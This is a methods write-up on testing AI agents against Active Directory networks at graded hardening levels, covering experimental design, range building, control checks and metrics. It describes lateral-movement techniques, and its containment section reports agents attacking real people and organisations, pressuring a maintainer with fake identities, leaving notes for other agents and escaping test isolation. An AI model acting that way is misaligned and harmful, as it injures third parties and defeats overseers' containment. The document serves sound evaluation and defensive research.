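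Results at level 4 have to be interpreted differently from the others, because the builders know of no working route and there may not be one. At levels 0 to 3, they can walk through a route before the trials, so an agent that fails has missed one that exists. At level 4, ten failures are to be expected, whereas one success is strong evidence about the agent and probably also reveals a fault that the builders overlooked. Such faults are common in real networks. The Five Eyes agencies attribute much of Active Directory's weakness to relationships between accounts and systems that the owners don't notice, and to every user being able to look up enough information to find them.

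If the route that stays open through level 3 is too easy, an agent may use it at the lower levels too. An agent that always begins by testing service accounts would take over the domain the same way at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its success rate would not change. That result would be true for this network and useful to a company with weak service accounts, but it would not measure how well the three controls work against an agent that needs the routes they close. The builders can make the surviving route longer or better hidden than the others, for example by giving the service account a password that takes hours to guess.

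Level 3 also needs a narrow definition, so it covers only the dedicated workstations and the rules about who may log on where. One of the Five Eyes principles for tiering is that nothing in a lower tier may control anything in a higher one. Read strictly, that principle would forbid the service account's forgotten right, which would move half of level 4 into level 3.

### Three controls, eight networks

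If the agent's success rate falls sharply between levels 1 and 2, the drop measures what credential protection adds to a network that already has random local passwords. It does not measure the effect of credential protection alone, or show whether credential protection needed the random passwords to work.

A factorial design answers those questions by testing the controls in every combination. Three controls, each on or off, give $2^3 = 8$ networks. To keep the next example short, let the goal be control of machine B. From A, the agent can get there with either the shared local password, whose hash it can take from the disk, or the technician's secret in memory. Suppose it lacks the skill to act through an open session, and has a 20% chance of getting in by some harder route if both of these fail. All the figures are invented.

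| Random passwords | Credential protection | Tiering | Agent reaches B | Ladder level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 90% | 0 |
| On | Off | Off | 90% | 1 |
| Off | On | Off | 90% | |
| Off | Off | On | 90% | |
| On | On | Off | 20% | 2 |
| On | Off | On | 90% | |
| Off | On | On | 90% | |
| On | On | On | 20% | 3 |

Random passwords alone do nothing, because the agent uses the technician's secret. Credential protection alone does nothing, because the agent uses the shared hash. Together they cut its success by 70 percentage points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one control depends on whether another is on. If $P_{rc}$ is the success rate with random passwords ($r$) and credential protection ($c$) off (0) or on (1), the size of the interaction is

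$$(P_{11}-P_{01})-(P_{10}-P_{00}) = (0.2-0.9)-(0.9-0.9) = -0.7.$$

On the ladder, the results would be 90%, 90%, 20% and 20%. A reader would probably conclude that random passwords have no effect and that credential protection accounts for the entire drop. If the designer had put credential protection on the first step, the same reader would have concluded the opposite. A company that trusted either ladder and installed only the control that seemed effective would still lose machine B 90% of the time.

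Testing only four of the eight networks would take less work, but the most obvious four would miss the interaction. These are the network with no controls and the three networks with one control each, and all four results would be 90%.

A statistician would more likely pick a balanced half of the eight networks, in which each control is on in two networks and off in two. One such half consists of the network with no controls and the three with exactly two. The agent scores 20% in the network with random passwords and credential protection, and 90% in the other three. Tiering has no effect in this example, and across all eight networks the agent averages 72.5% with or without it. But in this half the agent averages 90% with tiering and 55% without it, so tiering appears to help the attacker by 35 points. Random passwords and credential protection each appear to hinder the attacker by 35 points.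 Adding these three effects together reproduces all four results exactly, so the data don't reveal the error. The analysis cannot separate the effect of tiering from the joint effect of the other two controls, because in these four networks tiering is off exactly when the other two are both on or both off.

The full design also makes better use of each run. With ten runs per network, it compares 40 runs with a control on against 40 with it off, while one step of a ladder compares ten with ten. However, the averages can mislead. Random passwords lower success by 35 points on average here, but the effect in the table is always either zero or 70 points.

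Controls can also overlap, so that a second one adds little after the first. When the goal is the domain, credential protection and tiering both protect the domain administrator's secret on B. Sullivan and Locasto, in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, measure the overlap between two defences as the share of inputs covered by both among all those covered by at least one. If the inputs are secrets, credential protection covers the technician's on A and the administrator's on B, while tiering covers only the administrator's, so the overlap is one half. If an agent relies on reading the administrator's secret, the control that comes later on the ladder will seem to achieve nothing.

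Whether two controls interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with neither control, 40% with either one and 20% with both. In percentage points, the first control added lowers the success rate by 40 and the second by 20, so there is an interaction of 20 points. In ratios, there is no interaction, because each control halves the success rate whether or not the other is present. The designer should choose the scale before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that supports the preferred conclusion.

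A ladder is still the right choice for testing how an agent fares as a company works through a sensible programme of improvements, since companies add controls in some order and keep them. The factorial design is better suited to deciding which control to pay for. A designer who can build only one or two extra networks can run the ladder first, then use the extra networks to investigate the largest fall. In the example, that means building the network with credential protection but not random passwords. The 90% result on that network shows that credential protection did not cause the fall by itself. This shortcut can miss overlapping controls, because the results barely change when they are added. The designer should also repeat the runs on either side of the fall in case chance produced it.

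Level 4 doesn't fit into the table as a fourth switch because it contains many separate repairs. Testing every combination of ten controls would take 1,024 networks, which is too many to build. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* covers two methods that other branches of engineering use for this problem: combinatorial coverage, from software testing, and design of experiments, from hardware. Combinatorial coverage requires only that every pair of controls appear in all four on-and-off combinations, and six networks are enough for ten controls. Such a test can catch a pair of controls that conflict badly, but it cannot estimate how much each control contributes, for the same reason that half of the eight networks could not.

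### What DARPA's red teams did with layered defences

The usual argument for adding controls is that an intruder must get past all of them. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) analyses this strategy mathematically, calling it a blockade, along with a second strategy that relies on delay. He concludes that the number of defences needed grows more slowly than the number of attackers. To see why, suppose an attacker gets past each layer with probability $q$, independently of the other layers. It then gets past all $d$ layers with probability $q^d$, and the chance that at least one of $n$ attackers succeeds is at most $nq^d$. With $q = 1/2$, one extra layer offsets a doubling of the number of attackers.

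All of this depends on attackers having to cross every layer. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested that assumption with human attackers. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) reports that DARPA's programmes had run more than a dozen laboratory experiments since April 1999 with live red teams, groups of specialists who attack a system as a real adversary would.

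*Layering Boundary Protections* (Johnson and Benzinger, 2000) reports the experiment that most resembles a hardening ladder. The experimenters gave a base system a mission and a security policy, then built its boundary controller, which governs traffic between the system and the outside, in layers. They hypothesized that adding layers carefully and systematically would increase protection. The results tended to confirm this, as the layers had a cumulative effect against attacks from outside. But attackers often had other ways in that bypassed the layers. Johnson and Benzinger thought their data gave the hypothesis only limited support, and they stressed that designing such an experiment takes a lot of thought.

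A red team from Sandia National Laboratories met layered defences in a DARPA exercise in early 1999, possibly the same experiment. The team tended to work around the products in its path, and the first reading of the data was that breadth mattered more than depth. In a study of another product, which wrapped Windows programs in extra checks, the team judged that the wrappers would stop certain attacks but that a clever intruder could reach the same goal with different ones. This is the lesson that transfers most directly to agents. A first control on an open route may add far more protection than a second control on a route that is already closed, so a designer should map the routes before deciding what each level will contain.

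In the 1999 exercise, poorly coordinated layers also interacted in ways their designers had not intended, and the red team could use this to knock services out. Sullivan and Locasto reproduced a small version of the problem by running two ordinary antivirus programs on one machine and giving them harmless test files. The pairing caused protection to fail in about 25% of tests and detection to fail in about 5%. This is close to a worst case because antivirus programs compete for the same files. Random passwords and tiering are much less likely to conflict. *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems* (Wolff, 2016) argues more broadly that additional defences can create new vulnerabilities by interacting with what is already there, as a badly configured LAPS can.

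DARPA's researchers were also interested in work factor, the effort an attack requires. Sandia's team spent most of its time gathering intelligence about the target rather than attacking it. In a later exercise, the defenders changed the network's configuration during the attack, and early results suggested that this increased the work factor. An agent's effort is easier to record than a person's because the logs contain every command and token. A control may leave the success rate at 90% but double the tokens the agent uses for reconnaissance, which matters to anyone who pays for tokens or hopes to catch the agent while it searches.

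*DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) describes an experiment in which a red team ran most attacks twice, first against prevention and detection alone and then with automatic responses switched on. The results supported the hypothesis that such responses improve security. Pairing the runs removes much of the variation between attacks from the comparison, but it introduces two biases. People remember what they learned in the first run, which favours the attacker in the second, while repeating the same attack favours the defence, because a free attacker might have switched to a new one. Experiments with agents can avoid both problems if the experimenters wipe the agent's notes, so that it starts each run with no memory of the last, and let it choose its own route at every level.

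The DARPA results may overstate how well layers stop an agent. Sandia's team counted staying hidden as part of success and would give up rather than launch an attack it considered too risky. More layers could therefore have led it to abandon attacks that might have worked. If alerts carry no penalty on the range, an agent has no reason to give up early and will keep trying until its budget runs out.

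### Tying the levels to published baselines

A second laboratory can use "Level 3" only if it can build the same network, and a one-sentence description isn't enough for that. Two teams could both claim tiering but disagree about whether the backup server belongs in tier 0. The Five Eyes guidance puts backup servers there, together with domain controllers and the main certificate server. An agent that controls the backups can read a copy of the directory without touching a domain controller, so a team that leaves the backup server out of tier 0 builds a network that is easier to attack than others at the same level.

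Published baselines supply much of the missing detail. Microsoft issues security baselines, which are packages of recommended settings for particular versions of Windows. The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks, which number each recommendation and explain how to check it. Both mostly cover the settings of individual computers, so they suit levels 1 and 2. Tiering organizes the whole domain, so the Five Eyes guidance is a better reference for it.

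| Level | Published anchor | What the builders must still specify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, since no baseline recommends it | Every weak setting, one by one |
| 1 | CIS or Microsoft settings for local administrator passwords | Password length, how often it changes, and who can read it |
| 2 | CIS or Microsoft settings for Credential Guard and protected LSASS | The Windows version, and any machines without the protection |
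| 3 | Five Eyes principles for privileged access | The accounts and machines in tier 0, and where each account may log on |
| 4 | Five Eyes advice on individual techniques | Numerical limits, and the date of the list of known faults |

A baseline contains hundreds of settings, and some of them belong to other levels, so installing a whole baseline at level 1 would be simpler but would mix the levels. For example, Microsoft's Windows baselines have long included rules that stop local accounts from logging on over the network. With such a rule in force, an attacker cannot use the hash from A to log on to B, even if every workstation has the same password. A designer who applied the baseline to all five networks to keep the background constant would therefore cut the second link at level 0, and level 1 would show no effect. One solution is to apply the same baseline everywhere and publish a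 short list of exceptions for the settings that are meant to vary between levels.

Advice to administrators does not always specify a setting. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a minimum password length for service accounts, and anyone can check whether an account meets it. They also recommend keeping the number of such accounts to a minimum, but two careful teams could follow that advice and reach very different numbers. For the second kind of advice, the builders have to choose a specific setting, such as "four service accounts, none in a privileged group", and state it.

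Level 4 needs only part of the guidance, which covers 17 techniques roughly in the order intruders use them. This level should remove the techniques near the start of the list, such as guessing service passwords and abusing certificate templates. The last few serve mainly to keep control of a domain after taking it. For example, an intruder can forge login tickets with the domain's master key only after getting the key from a domain controller. Defences against these later techniques matter to a real company but can hardly change whether an agent reaches the goal.

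Baselines also change, as when Microsoft revises its settings for new versions of Windows. "Known misconfigurations" means those known on a certain date, and the training data of a 2026 agent may include faults that were unknown when a 2024 document was written. A level definition therefore needs the version or date of each document. The level names should also differ from the CIS Benchmarks' "Level 1" and "Level 2", which refer to basic and stricter settings.

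### Levels as ranks

The level numbers show only the order of the levels. The step from 0 to 1 changes how a company sets one kind of password, whereas the step from 3 to 4 may involve a dozen repairs. Averaging the levels an agent reached, or fitting a straight line through the success rates, wrongly treats these steps as equal. An experimenter can instead report the success rate at each level and test whether it tends to fall as the level rises.

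Level 3 ranks above level 2 because it includes all of level 2's controls and adds another. A network with only tiering and one with only random passwords can't be ranked this way, although an agent may find one of them easier to attack.

Laboratories can compare results without using the same set of hardening levels. If two laboratories define a level identically and use the same network, agent and budget, their success rates at that level are comparable, even if one tested four lower levels and the other only two.

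## Building networks that differ only in hardening

If an agent does worse at level 3 than at level 2, the experimenter can attribute the drop to tiering only when the two networks match in everything else, including their accidental faults. Building each network by hand makes this nearly impossible, because two builders, or the same builder on different days, make different mistakes.

### From one base to a fresh copy for every run

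The builders use a script to create one base network at level 0. They confirm that it works and save a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the state of every machine. They then write a configuration layer for each control, a short script that switches on that control and changes nothing else. To make level 2, for example, they restore the base snapshot, apply the layers for random passwords and credential protection, test both controls, and save a new snapshot. Each run uses a fresh copy of the snapshot for its level, and the builders delete the copy afterwards.

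Creating all five hardening levels from one snapshot is safer than running the whole build script five times. If the script fails partway and leaves a service switched off, all five levels inherit the fault, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. But every result then depends on a single base. Building a second base from scratch and applying the same levels to it would show whether a fault in the first had influenced the results.

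The simulated users should start work only after the layers are in place. Windows keeps a record of recent domain logons on disk so that people can still log on when no domain controller is available. If a domain administrator logs on to machine B while the builders are preparing the base, adding tiering later does not erase that record. An agent can test password guesses against it, though it cannot use the record in a pass-the-hash attack. A company that has only just introduced tiering will have records like this too. An experimenter who wants to study such a company can keep them, but should then include them in the definition of level 3.

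Active Directory also makes snapshots harder to use. The builders have to save and restore all the machines together, because a domain controller restored alone no longer matches the others. By default, Kerberos rejects a login if the clocks differ by more than five minutes, and its tickets expire after ten hours, so a session saved on Monday has no valid ticket by Thursday. The simplest solution is to have the technician and the administrator log on again after each restore and start the agent once both sessions are open.

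Someone may discover months after the tests that a hardening layer was never applied to one machine. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that buyers of AI evaluations should be able to find out whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. In a graded comparison, the builders can make this possible by storing the versions of the base, the layers and the agent's software with each run's log. They can then discard only the affected runs.

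### What a build script fixes and what it leaves open

Palmer and Chen build GOAD with Ludus, an open-source tool for creating ranges. Ludus runs on Proxmox, a virtualization system, and reads a file that lists the machines and the virtual networks connecting them. It builds clean machine templates with Packer and configures the machines with Ansible. Ansible configurations are organized into roles that the builder can assign to individual machines, so hardening layers such as LAPS and tiering can be separate roles. Comparing the files for two hardening levels then shows most of the intended differences.

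Some settings, however, are not in the file. Palmer and Chen's roles install Elastic's security software on every machine, but Palmer and Chen create the policy that governs it separately, in Elastic's cloud console. The range file doesn't contain the policy, only a token that determines which policy the machines receive. If somebody changed that policy from detecting attacks to blocking them, every network built afterwards would be harder to attack, but the file would look the same. Palmer and Chen mention another tool that can keep the console's settings in a file too.

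The build instructions download GOAD from its public repository without specifying a version, so a team that builds level 0 in March and level 3 in May could get two different versions of the lab. Builders can avoid this by using the same GOAD version for every level, keeping local copies of all installers, and turning off automatic updates once the base has reached its patch date.

GOAD also needs changes before it can serve as a base. Its planted weaknesses include guessable service passwords and faulty certificate settings, and an agent could use these easy routes at every level from 0 to 3. The builders therefore have to fix most of GOAD's flaws in the base, leaving only the routes that the levels are meant to close and the harder one that stays open at level 3.

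### Checking that each control works

A manipulation check is a test, run before the trials, that each control works at the hardening level where it should. It is needed because a build script that finishes without errors shows only that its commands ran. The term comes from psychology, where an experimenter who tries to make volunteers anxious first checks that they are anxious.

Controls can fail even when their settings look correct. In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), language models designed defences for an emulated company network and then configured its firewalls, routers and Linux machines. When one model wrote each configuration and another reviewed it, only 46.7% of the defences both hindered the attack and left the network's connections working. One recurring fault was a valid rule in the wrong place, such as on a path that the attack didn't use. The reviewer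 could find mistakes in the text of a configuration but not this one, which appeared only when the attack ran again. All the models were GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so skilled administrators would probably do better, but they could also miss a misplaced rule if they only read the settings.

Each check should run at every level, including those where the control is off. Machine A's local administrator password should work on machine B at level 0 and fail at level 1. If it fails at both levels, something else is blocking it, perhaps a baseline rule that stops local accounts from logging on over the network. A check at level 1 alone would miss this because the password would fail there as expected.

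| Control | What to test | A pass where the control is on | How it can be set but inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password randomization | Try A's local password on B, then B's own; try to read B's stored password with an ordinary account | B accepts only its own password, and the directory refuses the ordinary account | The policy misses some machines, or LAPS manages a new account while the old shared one still works |
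| Credential Guard | Read its running status; have a tester with administrative rights look for a dummy domain account's secret in memory | Windows lists it as running, and the tester cannot extract the secret | The machine lacks a required processor function or has not restarted |
| Protected LSASS | Read the startup log; try to open the process's memory with an ordinary program | The log confirms protection, and Windows refuses the program | The setting is in place, but the machine has not restarted |
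| Tiering | Try to log a dummy domain administrator on to B in each way the rules forbid | B refuses every attempt, while the dedicated workstation accepts the account | Another policy overrides the rule, or the rule omits one type of logon |
| Level 4 repairs | Test again for each known fault | No test finds the fault | The builders repaired one certificate template but missed a copy of it |

Windows lists Credential Guard's configured and running states separately. If an administrator turns it on for a machine that cannot support it, Windows can still start normally, with the feature configured but not running. A script that only reads the policy back would report success. Tiering can also fail when two policies each list barred accounts. Windows applies only the list from the policy with higher priority, so an old policy written for a backup program can let domain administrators log on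 to B again.

The checks change the network. They leave secrets in memory and entries in logs, and failed logins can lock an account. The builders should therefore run the checks on one copy of the network at each hardening level, then delete that copy. On the copies that agents will attack, they should only read the status of the controls, and read it again after each run. If an agent with administrative rights has turned a control off, that counts as part of its attack, since a real intruder could do the same.

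The network also has to remain usable. After each change, Frydman and colleagues contacted an internal machine and fetched a page from the internet, and they rejected any defence that broke either connection. About 12% of their full system's attempts broke at least one. A Windows range needs a broader check that an employee can open a shared file, a technician can repair a workstation and an administrator can create an account. Otherwise a hardening level might stop the agent only by breaking something that companies need.

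### Credential Guard inside a virtual machine

Credential Guard is the hardest of the three controls to reproduce in a range because it relies on a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer's processor and memory among virtual machines. On a physical computer, Windows starts a hypervisor underneath itself and uses it to separate ordinary Windows from a small protected area that holds the secrets. Microsoft calls this virtualization-based security (VBS).

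The protection relies on a second translation of memory addresses. Windows first translates the addresses that programs use into what it treats as physical addresses. The processor then translates these again, using a table that the hypervisor controls. The table for ordinary Windows has no usable entry for the memory that holds the secrets, so no address that ordinary Windows can produce leads there. The processor must support virtualization and this second translation. The machine also needs Secure Boot, which helps prevent anyone from replacing the hypervisor before it starts.

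In most ranges, Windows already runs in a virtual machine on a physical host with its own hypervisor. To use Credential Guard there, Windows usually has to start a second hypervisor inside the virtual machine, which is called nested virtualization. The host has its own table, $f_0$, which translates the virtual machine's supposed physical addresses into real ones. An address therefore has to go through $f_1$ and then $f_0$, but the processor can use only one such table at a time. The host usually solves this by building a combined table,

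$$f = f_0 \circ f_1,$$

and correcting it whenever the inner hypervisor changes $f_1$. It also has to imitate the processor when the inner hypervisor uses an instruction reserved for hypervisors, so one operation can require many switches between the two. This slows the machine down and puts more complicated software at risk of failure.

Some rented cloud machines lack the necessary processor functions. According to Help Net Security, AISI turned off VBS entirely in Zero Energy because it worked badly with nested virtualization. Turning off VBS disables both Credential Guard and memory integrity, which keeps unapproved code out of the core of Windows.

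One option is to run the machines that matter on bare metal, meaning physical computers with no other hypervisor underneath. In the running example, only A and B might be physical, while the servers stay virtual. Credential Guard would then work as it does in a real company, but the builders would have to rewrite two disks after every run and buy more computers to run several trials at once. A and B would also have to be physical at every level; otherwise, level 2 would differ from level 1 in hardware as well as in credential protection.

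The builders could also use a different host hypervisor. Microsoft's Hyper-V can provide the protected area to a Windows virtual machine directly, without a second hypervisor inside it. VMware's server product supports VBS through nested virtualization. Ludus runs on Proxmox, so a team that switched to either product would have to adapt its scripts. Proxmox can also expose the necessary functions, but the builders should test the machines under a heavy load for the full length of a run. They should also time a fixed task at each level. If Credential Guard makes B run at half speed, an agent with a two-hour limit may fail at level 2 because it ran out of time. A token budget is less sensitive to slow machines than a time limit.

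The builders can also leave Credential Guard off and say so. Level 2 would then contain only protected LSASS and should have a different name, so that readers don't confuse it with the full version.

Two extra sets of runs could still limit how much the missing feature might matter. In one, the technician's and the administrator's sessions stay open without Credential Guard, and the agent succeeds at rate $P_{\text{open}}$. In the other, neither person has logged on to A or B, and the agent succeeds at rate $P_{\text{none}}$. Credential Guard would hide the secrets but leave the sessions open, so it should give a result in between:

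$$P_{\text{none}} \le P_{\text{CG}} \le P_{\text{open}}.$$

This assumes that Credential Guard would protect only those two people's secrets, and that extra routes don't distract the agent. If the two rates are 85% and 90%, the feature could lower the success rate by at most about five percentage points, and physical machines may not be worth buying. If they are 20% and 90%, the experimenter cannot judge credential protection without the real feature.

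### Whether a route exists

If the builders plant a path, they can attribute a failure to the agent, but the score then measures how well the agent finds a route they already knew. That route may be much easier or harder to find than the mistakes in a real network. A network without a planted path, such as level 4, is closer to the real task, but when the agent fails, the builders may not know whether there was any route to find.

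Repeated failures do not resolve the doubt. Let $s$ be the probability, before any trials, that a route exists, and $q$ the agent's chance of completing it in one run if it does. After $n$ independent failures, the probability that a route exists is

$$\frac{s(1-q)^n}{s(1-q)^n + (1-s)}.$$

Suppose the probability $s$ that a network contains a route is 50%, and the agent fails ten times. Let $q$ be the agent's chance of succeeding on each attempt if a route exists. If $q$ is 20%, the ten failures lower the probability of a route to about 10%. If $q$ is 2%, they lower it only to about 45%. The experimenter doesn't know $q$, so ten failures could come from a secure network or a weak agent.

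Expert review is the way to look for routes that takes the least effort. Specialists who did not build the network read its design and settings, and are more likely than the builders to question an assumption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped AISI review Zero Energy's security architecture. Even so, an error in the range's router gave agents more access than AISI intended, so reviewers should examine the finished machines as well as the design.

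Attack-path mapping automates part of the search. BloodHound, a widely used tool for this, collects permissions, group memberships and open sessions from the domain and turns them into a graph whose points are accounts and machines. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take over or use the second. The builders then search for a chain of arrows from the agent's starting account to Domain Admins. At level 3 they should find the route they planned and no shorter one, and at level 4 they should find none. But the graph contains only the types of arrow the tool recognizes, so it can miss a password in a script or a flaw in a program.

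A human red team, starting where the agent starts and with the same goal, can find routes that the map leaves out. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* offers comparisons with human completion rates on the company's ranges. One success, by a person or another agent, proves that a route exists. If three skilled people each fail after a week, that is only moderate evidence that there is no route, because an agent may know techniques that they don't. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but two newer models succeeded, so the network as built had a route that Sol missed.

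These methods look for a route, but an agent can also fail because its tools don't work or its instructions are unclear. Researchers can test for this with a weak twin network, which is a copy of the level 4 network with one simple planted path added. The agent uses the same software, tools, prompt and budget as in the main trials. If it succeeds, it can at least operate in this environment, but if it fails here too, its level 4 trials were not a fair test of the controls.

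If an agent finds a new route at level 4, the builders should not repair it until all the runs are over, because later runs would then face a harder network than earlier ones. They can close the route in the next version of the range and keep the old snapshot for comparison.

### Users, old machines and administrators who break the rules

Some attack routes depend on what users do during the run. One route in GOAD, for example, involves intercepting a machine's login attempt and relaying it to another machine. Without background traffic there may be no login to intercept, and a control that blocks this route would appear to have no effect. Scripts that imitate users can supply the traffic on the same schedule at every level. If the technician is logged on to A from nine to eleven at level 1, the same should be true at level 2. Otherwise, an agent may fail at level 2 only because the session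 had closed.

Some scripted user behaviour has to change with the controls. At level 3, the domain administrator can no longer log on to B to install a program. If the user script drops the installation, tiering will look as effective as it can. In a real company, somebody still has to install the program, perhaps with a workstation administrator's account, which leaves that account's secret on B instead of the domain administrator's. The builders should choose a realistic substitute and describe it in the definition of level 3.

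Administrators also ask for exceptions. Suppose that each machine has a 1% chance of being exempt from the logon rules and holding a domain administrator's session during a run. If the exceptions are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ machines offers this route is

$$1-(0.99)^m.$$

This is about 5% for five machines, the size of GOAD, and about 39% for 50. Tiering can therefore look more effective in a small range than in a large company with the same habits. Builders can correct for this by planting exceptions at the rate expected in a network of realistic size.

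Old systems create a different kind of exception. A server that runs an outdated program may be unable to use Credential Guard, so any domain secret in its memory stays readable at level 2. Ghanem describes AISI's ranges as having a variety of operating systems, but Zero Energy had no legacy systems and no real users. The old server should stay in the network at every level, with whatever exemptions a company would give it. If builders replaced it at the higher levels, the comparison would measure modernization as well as hardening.

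### Replaying an attack and letting an agent search

Frydman and colleagues held the attacker fixed instead of letting it adapt. They used Caldera, a program that carries out a set list of attack steps, for four attacks on three emulated networks. The attacks included ransomware and lateral movement. After the models had configured a defence, Caldera repeated the same attack. The measure of effectiveness was the fall in the share of steps that succeeded,

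$$E = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}.$$

The researchers restored the original network before trying each new defence. They also added each defence that worked to a separate copy of the network. The total reduction levelled off at 52% by the fourth defence.

Caldera replays a fixed attack, so it behaves the same way each time on the same network. The researchers can therefore attribute any change to the defence, and they need far fewer runs than they would with an agent that varies. But the script cannot switch to another route when a defence closes the first. Suppose Caldera replayed the three-link intrusion at level 1. It would take the local password hash from A, B would refuse the hash, and the script would stop. An agent could instead read the technician's secret from A's memory and use it to reach B. The replay would go from complete success to failure, while the agent's success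 rate might not change at all. Frydman and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers that adapt. Their simulated computers ran only Linux, so they also did not test the three Windows controls.

Their score, the share of successful steps, can also change even when the attacker's success does not. A defence that blocks two early searches but does not stop the final data theft lowers the score. A graded comparison must measure whether the agent took over the domain, so it should not use this share as its main result.

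A replay is still useful as a manipulation check. The builders can script every route they know and run each script at every level to produce a grid showing which routes are open at each level. If an agent fails at level 2 where a scripted route still works, it has missed that route. If it succeeds at a level where every script fails, it has found something the builders did not know about, and they should examine its log for a new technique or a fault in the range.

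### Keeping the agent inside the range

An agent that is free to look for another route may look outside the range. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents did not break out of their isolated machines, because they already had internet access.

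The incident is especially relevant to tests on hardened networks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models to exceed that scope, although some agents did so even when they had all the instructions they needed. A level 4 network may have no route to the goal, so experimenters should expect more attempts to leave the range there than at level 0, and should have containment ready before they start.

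Outside access can also make runs depend on one another. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Restoring the network to a fresh copy does not remove notes an agent left on a public website.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, AISI reported that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its evaluations, and could now resume most of them. The August report had also included a promise to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Three weeks later, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5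 had attempted the attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off.

Turning off the internet changes the test because the agent can no longer look up documentation or fetch a missing tool. A local library of tools and saved web pages restores some of that help, and builders can provide the same library at every hardening level. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that OpenAI's frontier models similarly now use stored web content instead of the live internet during training.

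Isolation needs its own manipulation check. SC Media recounts a test by the evaluation company Irregular in which OpenAI's model was told it had no internet access, although it did. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Builders can guard against this by trying to reach the internet from every machine and using domain names that nobody can register. They should also test the service that looks up internet addresses, since an OpenAI research model got out through a misconfigured one in September. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends giving agents credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk.

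The monitoring must follow the same rules at every hardening level. It should react when an agent tries to leave the range but not when an agent attacks B, because reacting to those attacks would make it an active defender. If the monitoring stops a run, the experimenter should record that separately from an ordinary failure. Otherwise, a level at which agents often try to leave would appear to have better controls than it does.

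## Running the trials and comparing the results

Before the first run, the experimenter must decide what to measure, when to end a run, how many runs to make and which ones to count. A poor choice can create a difference between hardening levels that the controls did not cause, or hide one that they did.

### Success, steps, effort and alerts

Control of the domain remains the main outcome at every level, but it is a coarse measure. An agent that never moves beyond machine A and one that runs out of tokens just before taking control both score zero.

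Step counts separate those two agents, but steps rarely take equal amounts of work. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps but less than half of the work as measured in human hours. Its worst run completed 11 steps, so the average of about 16 doesn't show how widely the runs varied.

As the earlier example of tiering showed, step counts can't be used to compare progress when hardening changes the route. Writing a new list of steps for each level doesn't help, because 5 of 8 steps on one network and 5 of 12 on another are not comparable amounts of progress. A milestone can be compared across levels only if every route passes through it. On the ladder described earlier, the agent can reach the domain with the shared hash, with the technician's secret or through the service account,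 and the service account route doesn't pass through B. The only milestones common to all three routes are getting a secret that works somewhere other than A and taking the domain. The experimenter can record both at every level and use the detailed step list to work out where a run got stuck.

Hours, tokens and money all measure effort. Token counts depend less on computer speed than hours do, but two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Money puts models on a common scale, and *Metrics of model ability* (2026) points out that comparing an agent's expenditure with a human's also requires a common unit, such as dollars. Because prices change, token counts should appear beside the cost.

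Each reported time also needs a label identifying the runs it covers. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, presumably for one fast run. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours.

An attacker who can try again may care most about cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular proposed this measure, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. For example, if ten runs at level 0 cost $100 each and nine succeed, each success costs about $111. If ten runs at level 2 cost $200 each because they last longer, and two succeed, each success costs $1,000, so the controls have made a success about nine times as expensive. If no run succeeds, the experimenter can report only what the failures cost.

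Alerts are worth logging even when nobody responds to them. Longer runs tend to set off more alerts, so a higher count at level 3 may only mean that the runs lasted longer. The time between the first alert and the takeover is more informative, since it is the time a response team would have had to respond. If alerts carry no penalty, though, the agent has no reason to avoid them.

### Budgets and censored runs

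A censored run is one that reached its time or token limit before succeeding. It shows only that success, if possible at all, would have taken more than the limit.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting performance as a curve over the token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the score is a lower bound. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of The Last Ones as it approached its limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget might have raised its success rate above 3 in 10. No model AISI tested finished this range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten equal runs would therefore have produced ten failures, whereas a single run with the full budget had a chance of success.

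The effect also appears in shorter hacking tasks. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

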